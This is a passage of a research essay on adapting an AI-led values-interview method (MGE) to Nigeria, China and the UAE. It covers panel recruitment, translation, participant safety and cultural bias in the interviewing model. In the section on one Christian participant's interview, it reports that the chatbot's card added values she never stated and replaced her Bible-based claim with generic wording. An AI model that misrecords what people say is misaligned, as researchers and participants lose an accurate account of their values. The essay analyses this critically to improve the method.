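Going back to participants helps only if the team recruited the right people. Even before the interviews start, the team can create gaps in the cards through its choice of participants, languages and interviewing model.

### Who joins an online panel

Joining an online panel such as Prolific, which supplied the American participants, requires a device, a decent internet connection, a way to receive payment and some ease with reading and typing, usually in English. These requirements exclude far more people in Nigeria than in the United States, especially those who are rural, older or less schooled. A panel in Lagos will probably have many graduates who work in English and few farmers from the Hausa-speaking north. A panel in Shanghai will tend to miss older people and migrants from the countryside.

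In Dubai, the team has to decide whether it is studying citizens or residents, since the two studies would need different languages and would probably produce different graphs. About nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, many of them from South Asia, so a panel of English-speaking office workers could include hardly any Emiratis and no construction workers.

Quotas solve part of the problem. Matching a sample by political affiliation, as in the American trial, would mean little in China or the Emirates, where language, religion, schooling and region are more likely to matter. The team should also combine some of these quotas, such as religion with schooling and region. Otherwise, in Nigeria, it could fill its Muslim quota with graduates in Lagos and include nobody like a Muslim trader in Kano with six years of school.

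*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) offers a way to measure how far a sample is from its target. The index is one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\text{GRI} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_i - q_i|$$

Here $s_i$ is a group's share of the sample and $q_i$ its share of the population. Suppose half the adults in a country finished secondary school, but 90% of the sample did. The sample scores 0.6 on schooling, because 40% of its places went to people who finished school instead of people who didn't. The same sample could score 1, a perfect match, on sex, so calling a sample "balanced" means little unless the report names the characteristics.

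The World Values Survey is a useful guide to choosing languages because it asks its questions in native or dominant regional languages (*Aligned but Flattened*, 2026). *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) lists the share of interviews in each language for each country. In Nigeria, 54.6% were in English, 28.5% in Hausa, 13.7% in Yoruba and 3.2% in Igbo. An MGE study of 500 Nigerians with the same proportions would have about 273 interviews in English, 142 in Hausa, 69 in Yoruba and 16 in Igbo.

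Sixteen interviews in Igbo are too few to learn much from. The Igbo are one of Nigeria's three largest ethnic groups, but most of them presumably answered the survey in English. Someone who can do that may still use Igbo to talk about what she owes her parents. A team could let participants choose their language, set a minimum of perhaps 100 interviews in each language, and correct for the extra interviews when it combines the results.

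Quotas can only select from people who are already on the panel. To reach anyone else, the team would have to send local fieldworkers with tablets, which costs much more than an online study.

### How other international projects recruited

PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to learn what people in many countries want from AI. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific and had them talk in English with 21 language models and rate the replies.

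*Global Dialogues*, the Collective Intelligence Project's recurring consultation about AI, also recruits through Prolific. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform where people answer in their own words and vote on one another's answers. According to the organization's *2024 Annual Report*, the pilot reached 1,200 people in 68 countries and eight languages, and cost between a hundredth and a tenth as much as face-to-face alternatives, which the report puts at $1 million or more.

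Prolific matched each region's share of the sample to its share of the world's population. Where participants were hard to find, anyone in the region could join, so all the places for sub-Saharan Africa could go to whoever signed up first. Over seven waves, the samples scored above 0.97 on *The Global Representativeness Index* for gender and about 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 for country, gender and age combined. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because a sample of 1,000 people can't include every combination of country, gender and age in the right proportions.

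*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a study that covered a few countries in depth rather than many countries. Remesh recruited about 200 people in each of five countries: Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States.

The largest project is also the most similar to MGE in form. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, a version of the company's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. It asked a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. This shows that AI-led interviews can run in dozens of languages at once, but not that the interviews were equally good in every language.

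Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed, and acknowledges that participants had already found the product useful enough to keep using it. About 23,000 participants lived in North America and about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 2.5% of the interviews but has about 15% of the world's people. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

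| Project | Participants | Average per country | How people joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 20 | Through Prolific, in English |
| Global Dialogues, seventh wave | 1,022 | 16 | Through Prolific, with places allotted by region |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | about 1,000 | 200 | Through Remesh, in five chosen countries |
| Anthropic | 80,508 | 506, very unevenly spread | Open invitation to Claude users |

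An MGE team should copy the five-country study's plan rather than those of the global studies. With three transition stories each, 16 people would cast only 48 votes, too few to support a graph of any size, let alone to compare graphs between countries.

### A person, a family or a congregation

Participants in MGE write cards and vote individually. If a family makes its important decisions together, the team might want to interview the family together. A congregation could also approve a card, perhaps through its pastor or imam.

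In group interviews, people speak differently in front of those who have power over them. A daughter-in-law, for example, may say nothing. A card that an imam approves for his congregation shows what he is willing to endorse in public, and some members may disagree with it. If each household also gets only one vote when judging the stories, its members can't express disagreement there either.

It therefore seems best to recruit individuals and try group interviews with a few families. The team could interview the eldest son from the earlier example, his brother and his father separately, then ask them to write a card together. If they write on the joint card that the eldest must go home, but wrote only about kindness on their separate cards, the team missed a value that the family holds when it interviewed them individually. If the joint card only repeats the father's, the team has learned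 who has authority but has not found a shared value.

Some interviews will not be private, even if the team intends them to be. Where relatives share a phone, a husband may read his wife's answers over her shoulder or scroll through them later. The chatbot should ask at the start whether the participant is alone and can talk freely, and offer another time if not.

### What people will say in a logged chat

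Some women in the American trial told the chatbot that they had had an abortion or considered one. Nigerian law permits abortion only to save the woman's life, so using the same scenario there could lead participants to confess to a crime in writing. In China or the Emirates, a frank answer about politics or religion could be dangerous, especially for a foreign worker whose visa depends on an employer.

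Anthropic told its interviewees beforehand that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. It removed those details before its researchers analysed the answers, and people checked the chosen quotations again. These are sensible precautions against careless publication, but they do less to protect someone who fears that the authorities will demand the original logs or a relative will find the chat on her phone.

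Fear can also distort the results. A frightened participant may answer with an official slogan and stick to it. The interviewer could mistake her for an ideologue, and a researcher could conclude that people in her country value obedience to the state.

If the team deletes each transcript once the participant has approved her card, it cannot later check whether the chatbot changed what she said. It could instead ask separately for permission to keep the transcript and make clear that refusing does not affect payment. Participants who refuse will probably have more to hide, so the team should compare their cards with those of participants who agree. The team could also replace scenarios that invite confessions, or let people talk about somebody they know instead of themselves.

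### Translating words such as "meaningful" and "wise"

In back-translation, one person translates the English questions into a language such as Hausa. Another, who hasn't seen the original, translates them back into English, and the team compares the two English versions. This catches gross mistakes, but a literal translation can match the original when translated back and still mislead participants.

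For example, a Chinese translator might write "meaningful" as *yǒu yìyì*, and a second translator would turn this back into "meaningful". But Chinese schoolchildren write essays about "a meaningful day" on which they planted trees or helped an old person, so the phrase can suggest something morally worthy. Someone asked about a meaningful choice might describe a good deed instead of a decision that mattered to her.

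The words "value" and "wise" raise similar problems. The usual Chinese word for a person's values, *jiàzhíguān*, also appears in the official phrase "socialist core values", which people see on posters and learn at school, so asking about it may lead participants to repeat the slogan. The Arabic word for "wise", *ḥakīm*, is also one of the names of God. The Yoruba *ọgbọ́n* covers cleverness and sometimes cunning as well as wisdom. If participants take "wiser" to mean "cleverer", they will be judging a different quality from the one MGE is meant to measure.

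Survey researchers such as Janet Harkness developed team translation to deal with these problems, and the European Social Survey uses it. At least two people translate the questions independently, then discuss their versions with a reviewer who knows the subject. Someone with authority settles any disagreement. The team tests the translation on ordinary speakers and records why it chose each wording. For MGE, the team must include someone who understands what a constitutive attentional policy is. Otherwise, the translators won't be able to tell which differences between versions matter.

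*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) reports an international survey in several languages. Four specialists reviewed the questions for clarity and cultural fit, and the researchers then piloted them with 287 people. An MGE pilot could ask participants to explain in their own words what they thought the chatbot wanted to know. Even a pilot with a dozen people per language would show whether they take "wise" to mean "clever", "devout" or "old".

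Team translation was designed for fixed questionnaires, but MGE's chatbot composes many of its questions during the interview. Translators can agree on the opening questions and a list of preferred words, but they also need to read pilot transcripts to check the wording the chatbot generates on its own. They should treat the card in the participant's language as the original. The participant's approval applies only to the card she read, not to any English version the study needs.

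Someone who reads with difficulty may approve a card just to finish. A voice interview would help, with the software reading the card aloud one line at a time and asking about each line before reading the next. It also suits people who switch between Hausa and English in one sentence, as long as the speech recognition can transcribe them accurately, which the team should test for each language and accent. But other people in the room can overhear spoken answers more easily, and recordings are harder to make anonymous than text.

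### The leanings of the interviewing model

The model that interviews participants also writes their cards and the transition stories, so its leanings could affect the result at any stage. Researchers have found many signs of such leanings in models, mostly by giving them questionnaires.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models the moral foundations questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their cosine similarity (a measure of how alike two patterns of answers are, with 1 meaning identical) was on average 0.30 higher with Americans than with Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese also made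 little difference.

On the moral foundations questionnaire, care was the only foundation that helped explain the gap. The models and the Americans rated it very highly, while the Chinese participants gave it average ratings. A model with this leaning might turn an eldest son's duty into attentive concern, as the invented card "Devoted Presence" did. But Haslett and colleagues asked for numerical answers, so their study can't show how a model would summarise another person's values. Five of the models refused to answer some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, and a model that avoids that subject could not conduct the abortion interviews.

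Interviewing people in their own language may not be enough. Vicario and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 13 survey questions in the languages in which people had answered them. The questions asked whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified. The model's answers varied with the language but did not reproduce the differences between countries. The gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller in its answers than in the surveys, mainly because of questions about sex, abortion, divorce and euthanasia. The direction of the shift is less clear, because the paper describes the model in one place as more restrictive than non-Western populations on these subjects and in another as drawn towards the more accepting Western range.

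Other studies tested whether models can accurately estimate what people in different countries think. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) had 20 models estimate national attitudes on 23 moral topics and compared the estimates with the World Values Survey and a Pew survey. The average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest, which means the estimates accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in the West and just over a third elsewhere. All the questions were in English, and some of the models date back several years.

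In the conference abstract *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates for 48 nations with survey data from 90,802 people. The models described Western societies more accurately and stereotyped others, especially in the Middle East. The abstract gives no figures for the size of the errors. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) told small and medium-sized open models to answer as people from 19 cultures. The models mostly understated the differences between cultures, and larger models were not consistently better. The models' answers fit the human data worst for Japan, perhaps partly because Japanese respondents gave such low ratings.

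A model may make an Emirati participant sound more Western than she is if it has no information about her, and more pious than she is if it is told that she is Emirati. Telling the model where people live could therefore replace one bias with another, so the team should pilot the interviews with and without that information.

Newer models may do better, but researchers often test them in much the same way. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) is closer to MGE because its three models advised people on personal dilemmas. But it covered Nigeria only in English. Its benchmark also ranks Japan as more individualist than the United States, so some of the "bias" it detects could come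 from the benchmark.

Anthropic has also studied Claude's ordinary conversations, and *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that Claude tends to be warm in Hindi, challenging in English and Russian, and brief and deferential in Arabic. If it interviewed people the same way, it might press an American for details and let an Egyptian stop after one sentence. The Egyptian's card would then have fewer lines only because Claude asked fewer questions. The evidence for these differences is limited. According to The Decoder, the study covered 309,815 conversations, but its four dimensions explained only about 15% of the variation left after controlling for task, topic and users' values. A Claude model also assigned the labels, and Anthropic could not fully rule out that language affected its labels.

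A summary can accurately state what someone wants but omit the reason, which a values card is supposed to record. In Anthropic's 81,000 interviews, for example, Claude put each person's main hope for AI into a single category. "Financial independence" was especially common in East Asia, but when researchers read what these people had said, they found that many connected money to family obligations and filial piety. One Korean wanted money to provide for their parents' retirement.

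None of these studies tested whether a model interviews people fairly or writes accurate cards. A model that leans towards American answers may still record a Nigerian's values accurately, and one that matches the World Values Survey perfectly could miss half of what a participant tells it. The evidence is a good reason to test the interviewing model, but a team can't use it to decide which model to choose.

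### Letting participants choose between card-writers

To test card-writing, the team can give the same transcripts to two models and one trained local interviewer, and have each write a card for every participant. Each participant then sees her three cards in random order, without knowing who wrote which, and chooses the one that best captures what she cares about.

*AI and My Values* (2026) offers a precedent. Its 20 participants chose blind between two charts of their values, one based on their answers to Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and one that a model inferred from their chats. They were mostly in their early twenties and came from the researchers' own networks, so the study's design is more useful than its results.

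Asking participants is better than asking another model. Mohammadi and colleagues had models judge one another's reasoning. Approval from other models correlated with accuracy on the World Values Survey, but the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant on the Pew data. The other models still approved about three quarters of the explanations from the model that was least accurate on the World Values Survey. Two models can also share a leaning, even if one is Chinese and the other American.

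Suppose that 150 people in Kano take part, and that 50 of them began their interviews with a duty or a religious command. These results are invented:

| Card-writer | Began with a duty or command | Began with something else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Model B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Local interviewer | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 150 |

If the cards were equally good, each writer would get about 50 of the 150 choices, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 39 and 61. The local interviewer's 60 is within that range, so it is not clear evidence that her cards are better. But among the 50 participants who began with a duty or command, she got 28 choices, and chance would usually give her between 11 and 23. The models seem to write adequate cards for most people and worse ones for those whose values are hardest for MGE to record. The team should choose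 this comparison before it sees the results, since almost any data will show a striking difference in some subgroup.

Participants might choose a card because it is better written or more flattering. The cards should therefore be of similar length, and a native speaker who doesn't know their origin should correct the grammar in all of them. The team can also ask participants to cross out anything that is wrong and say what is missing. It could also show some participants an extra card from someone else with a similar concern. If many of them choose that card, participants' choices are weak evidence that a card is accurate.

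The local interviewer has biases too. She is probably a graduate, and if she is a Christian from Lagos, she may misread a Muslim trader in Kano as badly as a model would. She also works from a chatbot's transcript, so she can't recover a duty that the participant had no chance to mention. She would have to conduct some interviews herself to test the questions as well as the cards.

Running the same comparison in Ohio would help explain the result. If an interviewer from Ohio also does better than the models with people who begin with a duty, the models are probably poor at recording duties anywhere. If the models fall behind only in Kano, language or culture is a more likely cause. In that case, the team could give the models some of the local interviewer's best cards as examples and repeat the test with new participants.

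## Rewriting the interview and the values card

A values card can't record a duty that the interview never brought out, so the questions may need changing too. Klingefjord and colleagues print one full interview, with the Christian participant whose card became "Religious Adherence". It shows how questions can miss what a person means.

### Six questions about a command

In her opening answer, she said that life is sacred to God. The chatbot replied that she seemed to "value life as sacred" and asked for a personal story. She instead argued that people in ancient times had ways to abort babies, and God never exempted babies from the commandment not to kill. Like a lawyer reading a statute, she considered a possible exception and found that the text didn't contain it. An interviewer who wanted to know what she attends to could have asked how she decides whether the Bible allows an exception.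 The chatbot thanked her for her personal perspective and asked for a time when her faith had guided her.

Her college story was about a time when it hadn't. She said she was scared and worried and did not fully consider the outcome. The chatbot summarized this as how she makes decisions, by paying attention to her fear and worry, considering other people's feelings, and reflecting on the full outcomes of her actions. She had said that she now thinks of others, but the rest came from her account of a mistake. She didn't correct the summary and added only that these things would help if she remembered to look to the Bible. The chatbot then asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed in nearly the same words.

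The chatbot asked for more detail six times before it wrote the card, but it never asked what the commandment requires, how she knows, or whom it binds. The card has four lines, about situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit those beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. She had not mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card omits her mentions of the Bible, the baby's pain, and a fear that made her think mostly of herself.

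The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech*, an undated description of the software, claims that the chatbot double-checks that it is "not incepting values in people's minds". In this interview, the chatbot's only visible check on the finished card was to ask her whether it was accurate. She answered "Yes exactly", then objected that it should apply only to Christians. Her approval is evidence that the card was roughly right, but she also approved two feelings that the software had supplied.

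### From the Bible to "the user's religious beliefs"

The chatbot's first reply had already changed "Life is sacred to God" into something that she values. This loses little, since a person can value life because God holds it sacred, and an interviewer has to attribute beliefs to someone. The decisive change came in the card, which replaced the Bible with "the user's religious beliefs". That phrase fits any religion, not only hers, and leaves out her claim about what is true for everyone.

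Developers have a good reason to want such a change. Suppose a Muslim participant is equally sure that Christianity is mistaken. No chatbot can act on both claims, but both participants might accept one that helps each user follow their own faith. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he argued that citizens who disagree about religion should settle fundamental political questions with reasons that others could reasonably accept. Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, objected that many believers think they ought to base such decisions on their faith, so Rawls's rule is a much greater burden on them than on secular citizens.

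Even if Rawls is right, his argument applies to the shared system, not to the record of what one person values. MGE is supposed to collect values and then reconcile them. Here the interview did both at once, and nobody who saw only the graph could tell that she had rejected the compromise.

The compromise wasn't needed for this scenario, because the girl asking for advice was a Christian. A card about helping a Christian turn to the Bible would have fitted both the question and the participant. The participant had also limited her claim to Christians before the card was written, when she said that reading the Bible helps "me and other Christians".

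The chatbot could have explained what would happen to the card instead of telling her that it was specific to her. It could have said, "People of other faiths will use this chatbot too. I can record that you want this only for Christians. Separately, could you accept a chatbot that helps people of each faith follow their own? You can say no." The team would then have her value and a separate answer about what she would tolerate in a shared system.

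A team may also need help noticing what a card has lost. *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025) has an interview protocol for two groups, theologians with no background in computer science and computer scientists with no religious affiliation. An MGE team could have one reader of each kind compare a sample of cards with their transcripts. A theologian would probably see immediately that "the Bible" and "religious beliefs" are not interchangeable.

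### The four strategies

The chatbot's four strategies (similar choices, the good behind a rule, personal history and role models) each assume something about the participant. The chatbot usually starts by asking about similar choices, which moves the conversation from opinions about a stranger to the participant's own conduct. This assumes that the participant has faced something similar and saw it as a choice, but the eldest son who moved home did not see moving as a choice.

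The chatbot can ask what good lies behind a rule, and also what the participant pays attention to when deciding that the rule is right. These questions assume that the rule serves some further good and that the participant is in a position to judge the rule. A Muslim who avoids pork because God forbids it may say, when pressed for a reason, that pork is unhealthy. She may well believe this, but she would still avoid pork if doctors recommended it, so a card about health would misrepresent her.

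The rewritten interview asks for personal history only from people who can't answer in general terms. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that only someone who regularly acts on a value becomes familiar with the path of attention that goes with it, so a personal story should be harder to fake than a slogan. However, some people consider it boastful to describe their own good conduct, and others can't tell their story without exposing a relative. For the Christian participant, the difficulty was that her most relevant story was about failing to live by her value.

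The question about role models assumes that people admire their role models for how they make choices, and that they can guess what those models are thinking. Both assumptions may hold when the role model is a favourite aunt. But a Muslim may think it presumptuous to guess at the Prophet's thoughts, and a Chinese participant who names Lei Feng, a soldier whom schoolchildren learn to admire for his selflessness, may repeat what the textbook says about him.

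The questions in this table are proposals, and nobody has tried them in an MGE study.

| Strategy | Sign of trouble in the transcript | Proposed question |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | "I had no choice", or a switch to a less serious subject | "Has something like this ever fallen to you? What would it have been wrong to overlook?" |
| The good behind a rule | The participant names a benefit when asked, then goes back to the rule | "What does someone who keeps this rule well notice that a careless person misses?" |
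| Personal history | Answers about "we" or "people", or a story about a lapse that the chatbot takes as a model | "Tell me about a time when you or someone close to you did this well or badly. What did that person notice or miss?" |
| Role models | A list of virtues with no situation | "What did this person do that people still talk about? When you try to follow that example, what do you watch for?" |

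All four questions still ask what people notice, so the answers can go on a values card. The question about keeping a rule well is probably the most useful, because it lets the chatbot learn about a command without asking the participant to justify it. Most religious traditions distinguish keeping a rule properly from going through the motions, so believers should have plenty to say. This question might have led the Christian participant straight to the fear that stops a student from thinking about anyone else.

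The chatbot also has to check that what a person attends to is part of living well, and not just a means to something else. Its question about feeling more confident was a poor check, since it invited her to describe the Bible as a means to confidence. Older guides for human interviewers are more careful. For example, *values elicitation technique veting* has a team find one value and then check whether it is an attentional policy, whether its benefits are diffuse (so that the person isn't pursuing one particular outcome), and whether it was the source of meaning in the story. The accompanying *VET Interview Worksheet* suggests asking, "If any single benefit was removed, would you still choose to live this way?"

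The question needs a small change for a duty, because the word "choose" brings back the original problem. The chatbot could ask her, "If reading the Bible did not make you more confident, would it still be right to turn to it?" She would almost certainly say yes, and the card-writer would know to leave confidence off the card.

### Starting from something other than a choice

People may also need a different first question. Another guide for human interviewers, *wisdom moves*, offers seven questions for interviewees who don't know what a personal value is in this sense, and warns that the questions probably won't produce a value straight away. Its practice case is a woman whose ex-boyfriend ignores her during a yoga class. A team in Kano would need practice cases that its own interviewers recognise, and could let participants choose from several opening questions.

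The interview could open with an obligation. In the parenting scenario, the chatbot could ask what a parent owes a child who refuses to study, and what the child owes in return. It could then bring the conversation back to attention by asking what a parent would be wrong to overlook. This question suits both people who deliberated and people who never saw an alternative. But it biases answers towards mistakes and blame, so the chatbot should also ask what a parent would be glad to have noticed.

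People who often reason with proverbs can easily start with one. An Igbo participant might say that what an elder sees sitting down, a child can't see standing up. On its own, this is as vague as any slogan, so the chatbot can ask when the participant last heard somebody say it, what the elder had seen, and when the proverb would be bad advice. The last question matters because most cultures have proverbs that give opposite advice, and when people use each one shows what they value.

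Asking about scripture may turn the interview into a test. Participants may feel ashamed if they can't remember the verse, or they may recite it and stop. It is better to ask which teaching comes to mind and how they followed it on a particular day. For people with little schooling, asking about an admired elder is a gentler way to begin, provided that the chatbot asks for something the elder did rather than what the elder was like.

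Some duties are so routine that no opening question will bring them up. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), which collected 21 Korean Christians' opinions on a workbook of four AI systems, followed a diary and interview study by the same researchers. Five of the 21 had also taken part in that earlier study. An MGE team could use diaries too, asking participants to note for a few days what they did because it was due to someone. The woman who supports her brother's family would then have an entry about it, and the chatbot could begin there. Diaries take time and some participants drop out, so a team would probably use them with only a small part of its sample.

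New openings can also influence participants' answers. In Savani's experiments, asking Americans to think about choices changed their later answers, and asking about obligations could easily do the same. A team should assign openings at random in a pilot in both Ohio and Kano. If starting from an obligation produces more cards about duty in both places, the effect is not limited to Kano, and the American graph may have left out duties too. The team would still have to ask participants which card fits them better, because an opening that produces more duties isn't necessarily more accurate.

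### Talking to relatives together

When a family makes its decisions together, interviewing its members together may bring up things that none of them would mention alone. For example, a father describes what he did, his daughter says that Grandmother made him do it, and the interviewer learns whose demand he was meeting. The danger is that the most senior person speaks for everyone.

*Beyond Value Elicitation* describes a way to observe this. A researcher led ten people, in two groups, through a story about online privacy in which they played themselves. In one scene, an elderly concierge asks for help setting up an email account, and the players have to decide whether to spend time on him. Players wrote in diaries whether they agreed with the others' decisions and how the group had influenced their own. The researcher noted who dominated, who deferred, and who looked for approval before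 acting.

One player had a background in law enforcement, spoke with confidence, and often swayed the group. In a questionnaire a few days later, the player said they would scan a QR code outside a bar without checking where it came from. A model that had read everything about this player correctly predicted only six of their ten answers. Someone who leads a discussion may be a poor guide even to their own behavior, let alone other people's.

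In a family version, the interviewer might describe an uncle who needs money for an operation in the week when school fees are due. Before any discussion, each relative would privately tell the chatbot what ought to happen and what it would be wrong to forget. The family would then talk it over while the interviewer noted who changed their mind and after whose remark. Afterwards, each person would say in private whether they agreed with the result. An old way to limit deference is to let the youngest speak first, much as judges in capital cases give their opinions starting with the most junior in the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law. Private answers are safer in a family, because a daughter-in-law who speaks first may have to live with having contradicted her father-in-law.

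The two games lasted 84 and 126 minutes, far longer than a typical MGE interview, so the game is practical for only a handful of families. Its main use would be to find duties that the individual interviews miss, so that the team can add questions about them.

The study's other proposal was to have a language model act as an anthropologist. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o an overview of anthropological theory, a description of the game, and each player's records, and asked it to write a moral profile. It then predicted the player's answers to ten new yes-or-no questions about privacy and got 81% right. Without the anthropological theory it got 68%, and with only the player's records it got 51%, about the same as chance.

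This suggests that a model needs to know the setting in which people said things, and an MGE card-writer could be given a short briefing on local family roles and religious terms. But ten people answering ten questions allow only 100 predictions, and the players had similar cultural backgrounds. The researchers also didn't compare the game with an ordinary interview, so the result is evidence about the instructions to the model, not about whether role-play is a better way to learn what people value. We also don't know how well a model would do if it always guessed the cautious answer, which is presumably common when the questions are about scams.

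The anthropologist's instructions are biased too. The model had to avoid statements of the form "the user is X" and conclude by describing each person's moral world as a "situated assemblage rather than a fixed profile". This is a sensible warning against stereotypes, but the Christian participant thinks God's law is fixed and that she has come to understand it better. A profile written to these instructions would be no closer to her view than "Religious Adherence" was.

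### Asking people what they thought the question meant

Survey researchers use cognitive interviewing to find out how people understand a question before relying on the answers. They have participants think aloud while answering, or ask them follow-up questions such as "What does 'serious illness' mean to you here?" Gordon Willis's *Cognitive Interviewing* (2005) is a standard guide.

MGE needs this for its cards as well as its questions. In a pilot, an interviewer could ask, for each line of an approved card, what a person who followed it would do. The interviewer should also ask about the pronouns and general terms. If somebody had asked the Christian participant whom she pictured when she read "the user", she would probably have said a Christian girl. Her "Yes exactly" would then be consistent with her later objection, because she had approved the card for the person she had in mind.

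The answers help distinguish problems that look alike in a transcript. Suppose a man in Kano says "nothing" when the chatbot asks what he paid attention to. If he took the question to be about whether he had been distracted, the team needs a better translation. If he understood it and thinks a decent person doesn't stop to look around before helping his father, a better translation won't help, and the chatbot should ask what he noticed once he was there.

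Follow-up questions can feel like a test, particularly to people who associate questions about meaning with school. Interviewers can reduce this feeling by saying that the team is checking its own wording and by giving examples of earlier questions that turned out to be bad. They can also ask about a stranger's card, since criticising it is less awkward than correcting the interviewer.

### Three optional fields for the card

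Better questions will be of little use if the card has nowhere to put the answers. A proposed change is to add three optional fields below the attentional policies: to whom the thing is owed, on what authority, and whether it binds others. This invented card uses what the Christian participant actually said:

> *Turning to Scripture*
>
> Help a Christian face a hard decision by looking at what the Bible teaches.
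>
> - TEACHINGS that bear on what she is about to do
> - PAIN that the baby would feel
> - FEAR that could make her think only of herself
> - OUTCOMES she has not fully considered
>
> Owed to: God
>
> Authority: the Bible
>
> Binds others: yes, everyone

She would have to confirm every line, especially the last. But the field brings out a distinction that the original interview missed, between believing that a law applies to everyone and wanting software to press it on everyone. She believed that God's law applies to everyone, but she asked the chatbot only to support *Christians* in following it, not to convert Buddhists.

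The chatbot should ask about these fields after the participant has approved the attentional policies, and should make it easy to leave them blank. Otherwise, people may invent an authority because the form seems to require one. Americans should get the fields too. A woman with a card called "Informed Autonomy" might say that every patient is owed it, that all doctors are bound by it, and that its authority comes from human rights. Few people notice that her card also makes a claim on others, because the claim is familiar.

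The new fields would change how the software finds duplicates. At present, it might merge the eldest son's card with the Ohio woman's. With the new fields, his card would show that he owes the care to his parents and that other eldest sons have the same duty, while both fields might be blank on hers. The software could then link the cards as similar in practice without treating them as the same value.

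### What the old format kept out

These changes have a drawback, because the original card is narrow partly by design. The Meaning Alignment Institute wrote in its design post that the interview should get beneath "bad values" such as "white supremacy" or "making the suckers pay" to a relatable motive, such as protecting one's community, that the participant could endorse on reflection. The software's wording makes it easier for people with different ideologies to accept the same card. A field for authority lets a white supremacist write "the survival of my race", and a field for the people the value binds lets him apply it to his neighbours.

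Slogans are easier to exclude than sincerely held cruel values. The team can still require every card to have several specific attentional policies, which the optional fields can't replace. "Pro-life, on the authority of the Bible" and "harmony, on the authority of the Party" would then not qualify as cards. This rule works against slogans because a person who only repeats one usually can't say what to look for when applying it. It won't exclude many sincerely held cruel values, because the people who hold them often can.

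The original format doesn't really stop him either. It records that he wants to protect his community but omits whom he wants to protect it from. A developer training a chatbot may want that omission, but it misleads anyone studying what a population values, because the graph will show more agreement than there is. A reasonable compromise is to collect the fields, publish them with the research data, and let the developer decide openly which of them may affect the model. The developer would then have to defend leaving something out, rather than rely on an interview that never recorded it.

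The new fields could also make the voting results less reliable. The American participants could cast at most 1,500 votes on their 85 cards. If the new fields split 20 of those cards in two, the same votes would have to cover 105 cards, and some comparisons would have too few votes to be informative. So it would be wise to pilot the fields and keep only those that participants use and that change how somebody reads the card.

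### Telling a duty from pressure

A harder objection is that people may fill in the fields under pressure. A woman might write that she owes her husband obedience and name him as the authority for it. The interviewer could ask whether she could manage without him or would be ashamed to refuse him, but her answers wouldn't settle whether she wrote this under pressure, because people can depend on others or feel shame and still act willingly.

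It is better to ask about endorsement and pressure separately. To learn about endorsement, the chatbot could ask what doing this duty well involves, what would count as asking too much, and whether she would want her daughter to have the same duty. To learn about pressure, it could ask what would happen if she stopped. The answers can be combined in a simple way, which is again only a proposal:

| | Little would happen if she stopped | She would suffer if she stopped |
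|---|---|---|
| She thinks it right and can say what doing it well involves | Record it as a value | Record it, and note the penalty separately |
| She doesn't think it right, or can't say why it matters | Probably a habit | Treat it as pressure and don't make a card from it |

Most mistakes are likely to occur in the top right-hand box. An interviewer may discard a value the woman holds because they dislike the penalty, or overlook the penalty because they admire the value. A card can record her care for her husband's parents without suggesting that she accepts being punished for neglecting them.

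Hypothetical questions can help if they remove the threat of punishment but leave the duty in place. "Would you still do it if nobody found out?" does this. "Would you still do it if your mother-in-law said you needn't?" removes the duty itself, as when a creditor cancels a debt. A woman who would stop in that case may have been entirely sincere, so her answer is not a sign of pressure. The question about secrecy fails with many believers, who think that God would find out. The chatbot could instead ask them whether they would be relieved or sorry if God had never asked them to do it.

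These questions can't protect someone who is too frightened to answer honestly, or who has learned to want what she can't refuse. The philosophers Westlund and Oshana disagree about whether willing submission can be autonomous, so they would also disagree about what to do with some of the answers. A team can at least let people skip the questions. If someone describes threats or violence, the chatbot should stop looking for a value and offer a local source of help, which the team must have arranged in advance.

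Interviewers should ask the same questions about independence. A young man in Ohio may say he left home because a person should make his own way. If he can't say what is good about doing so, and admits that his friends would have laughed at him for staying, he is in the bottom right-hand box too.

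## Asking which value is wiser

After the interviews, the team ranks the cards using participants' judgments about transition stories. On MGE's definition, one value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one there. Klingefjord and colleagues prefer this to a poll because people's values improve as they live, and a poll would pick "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". In the American trial, however, GPT-4 wrote every proposed improvement, and participants could only answer yes, no or not sure.

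### How the software writes a story

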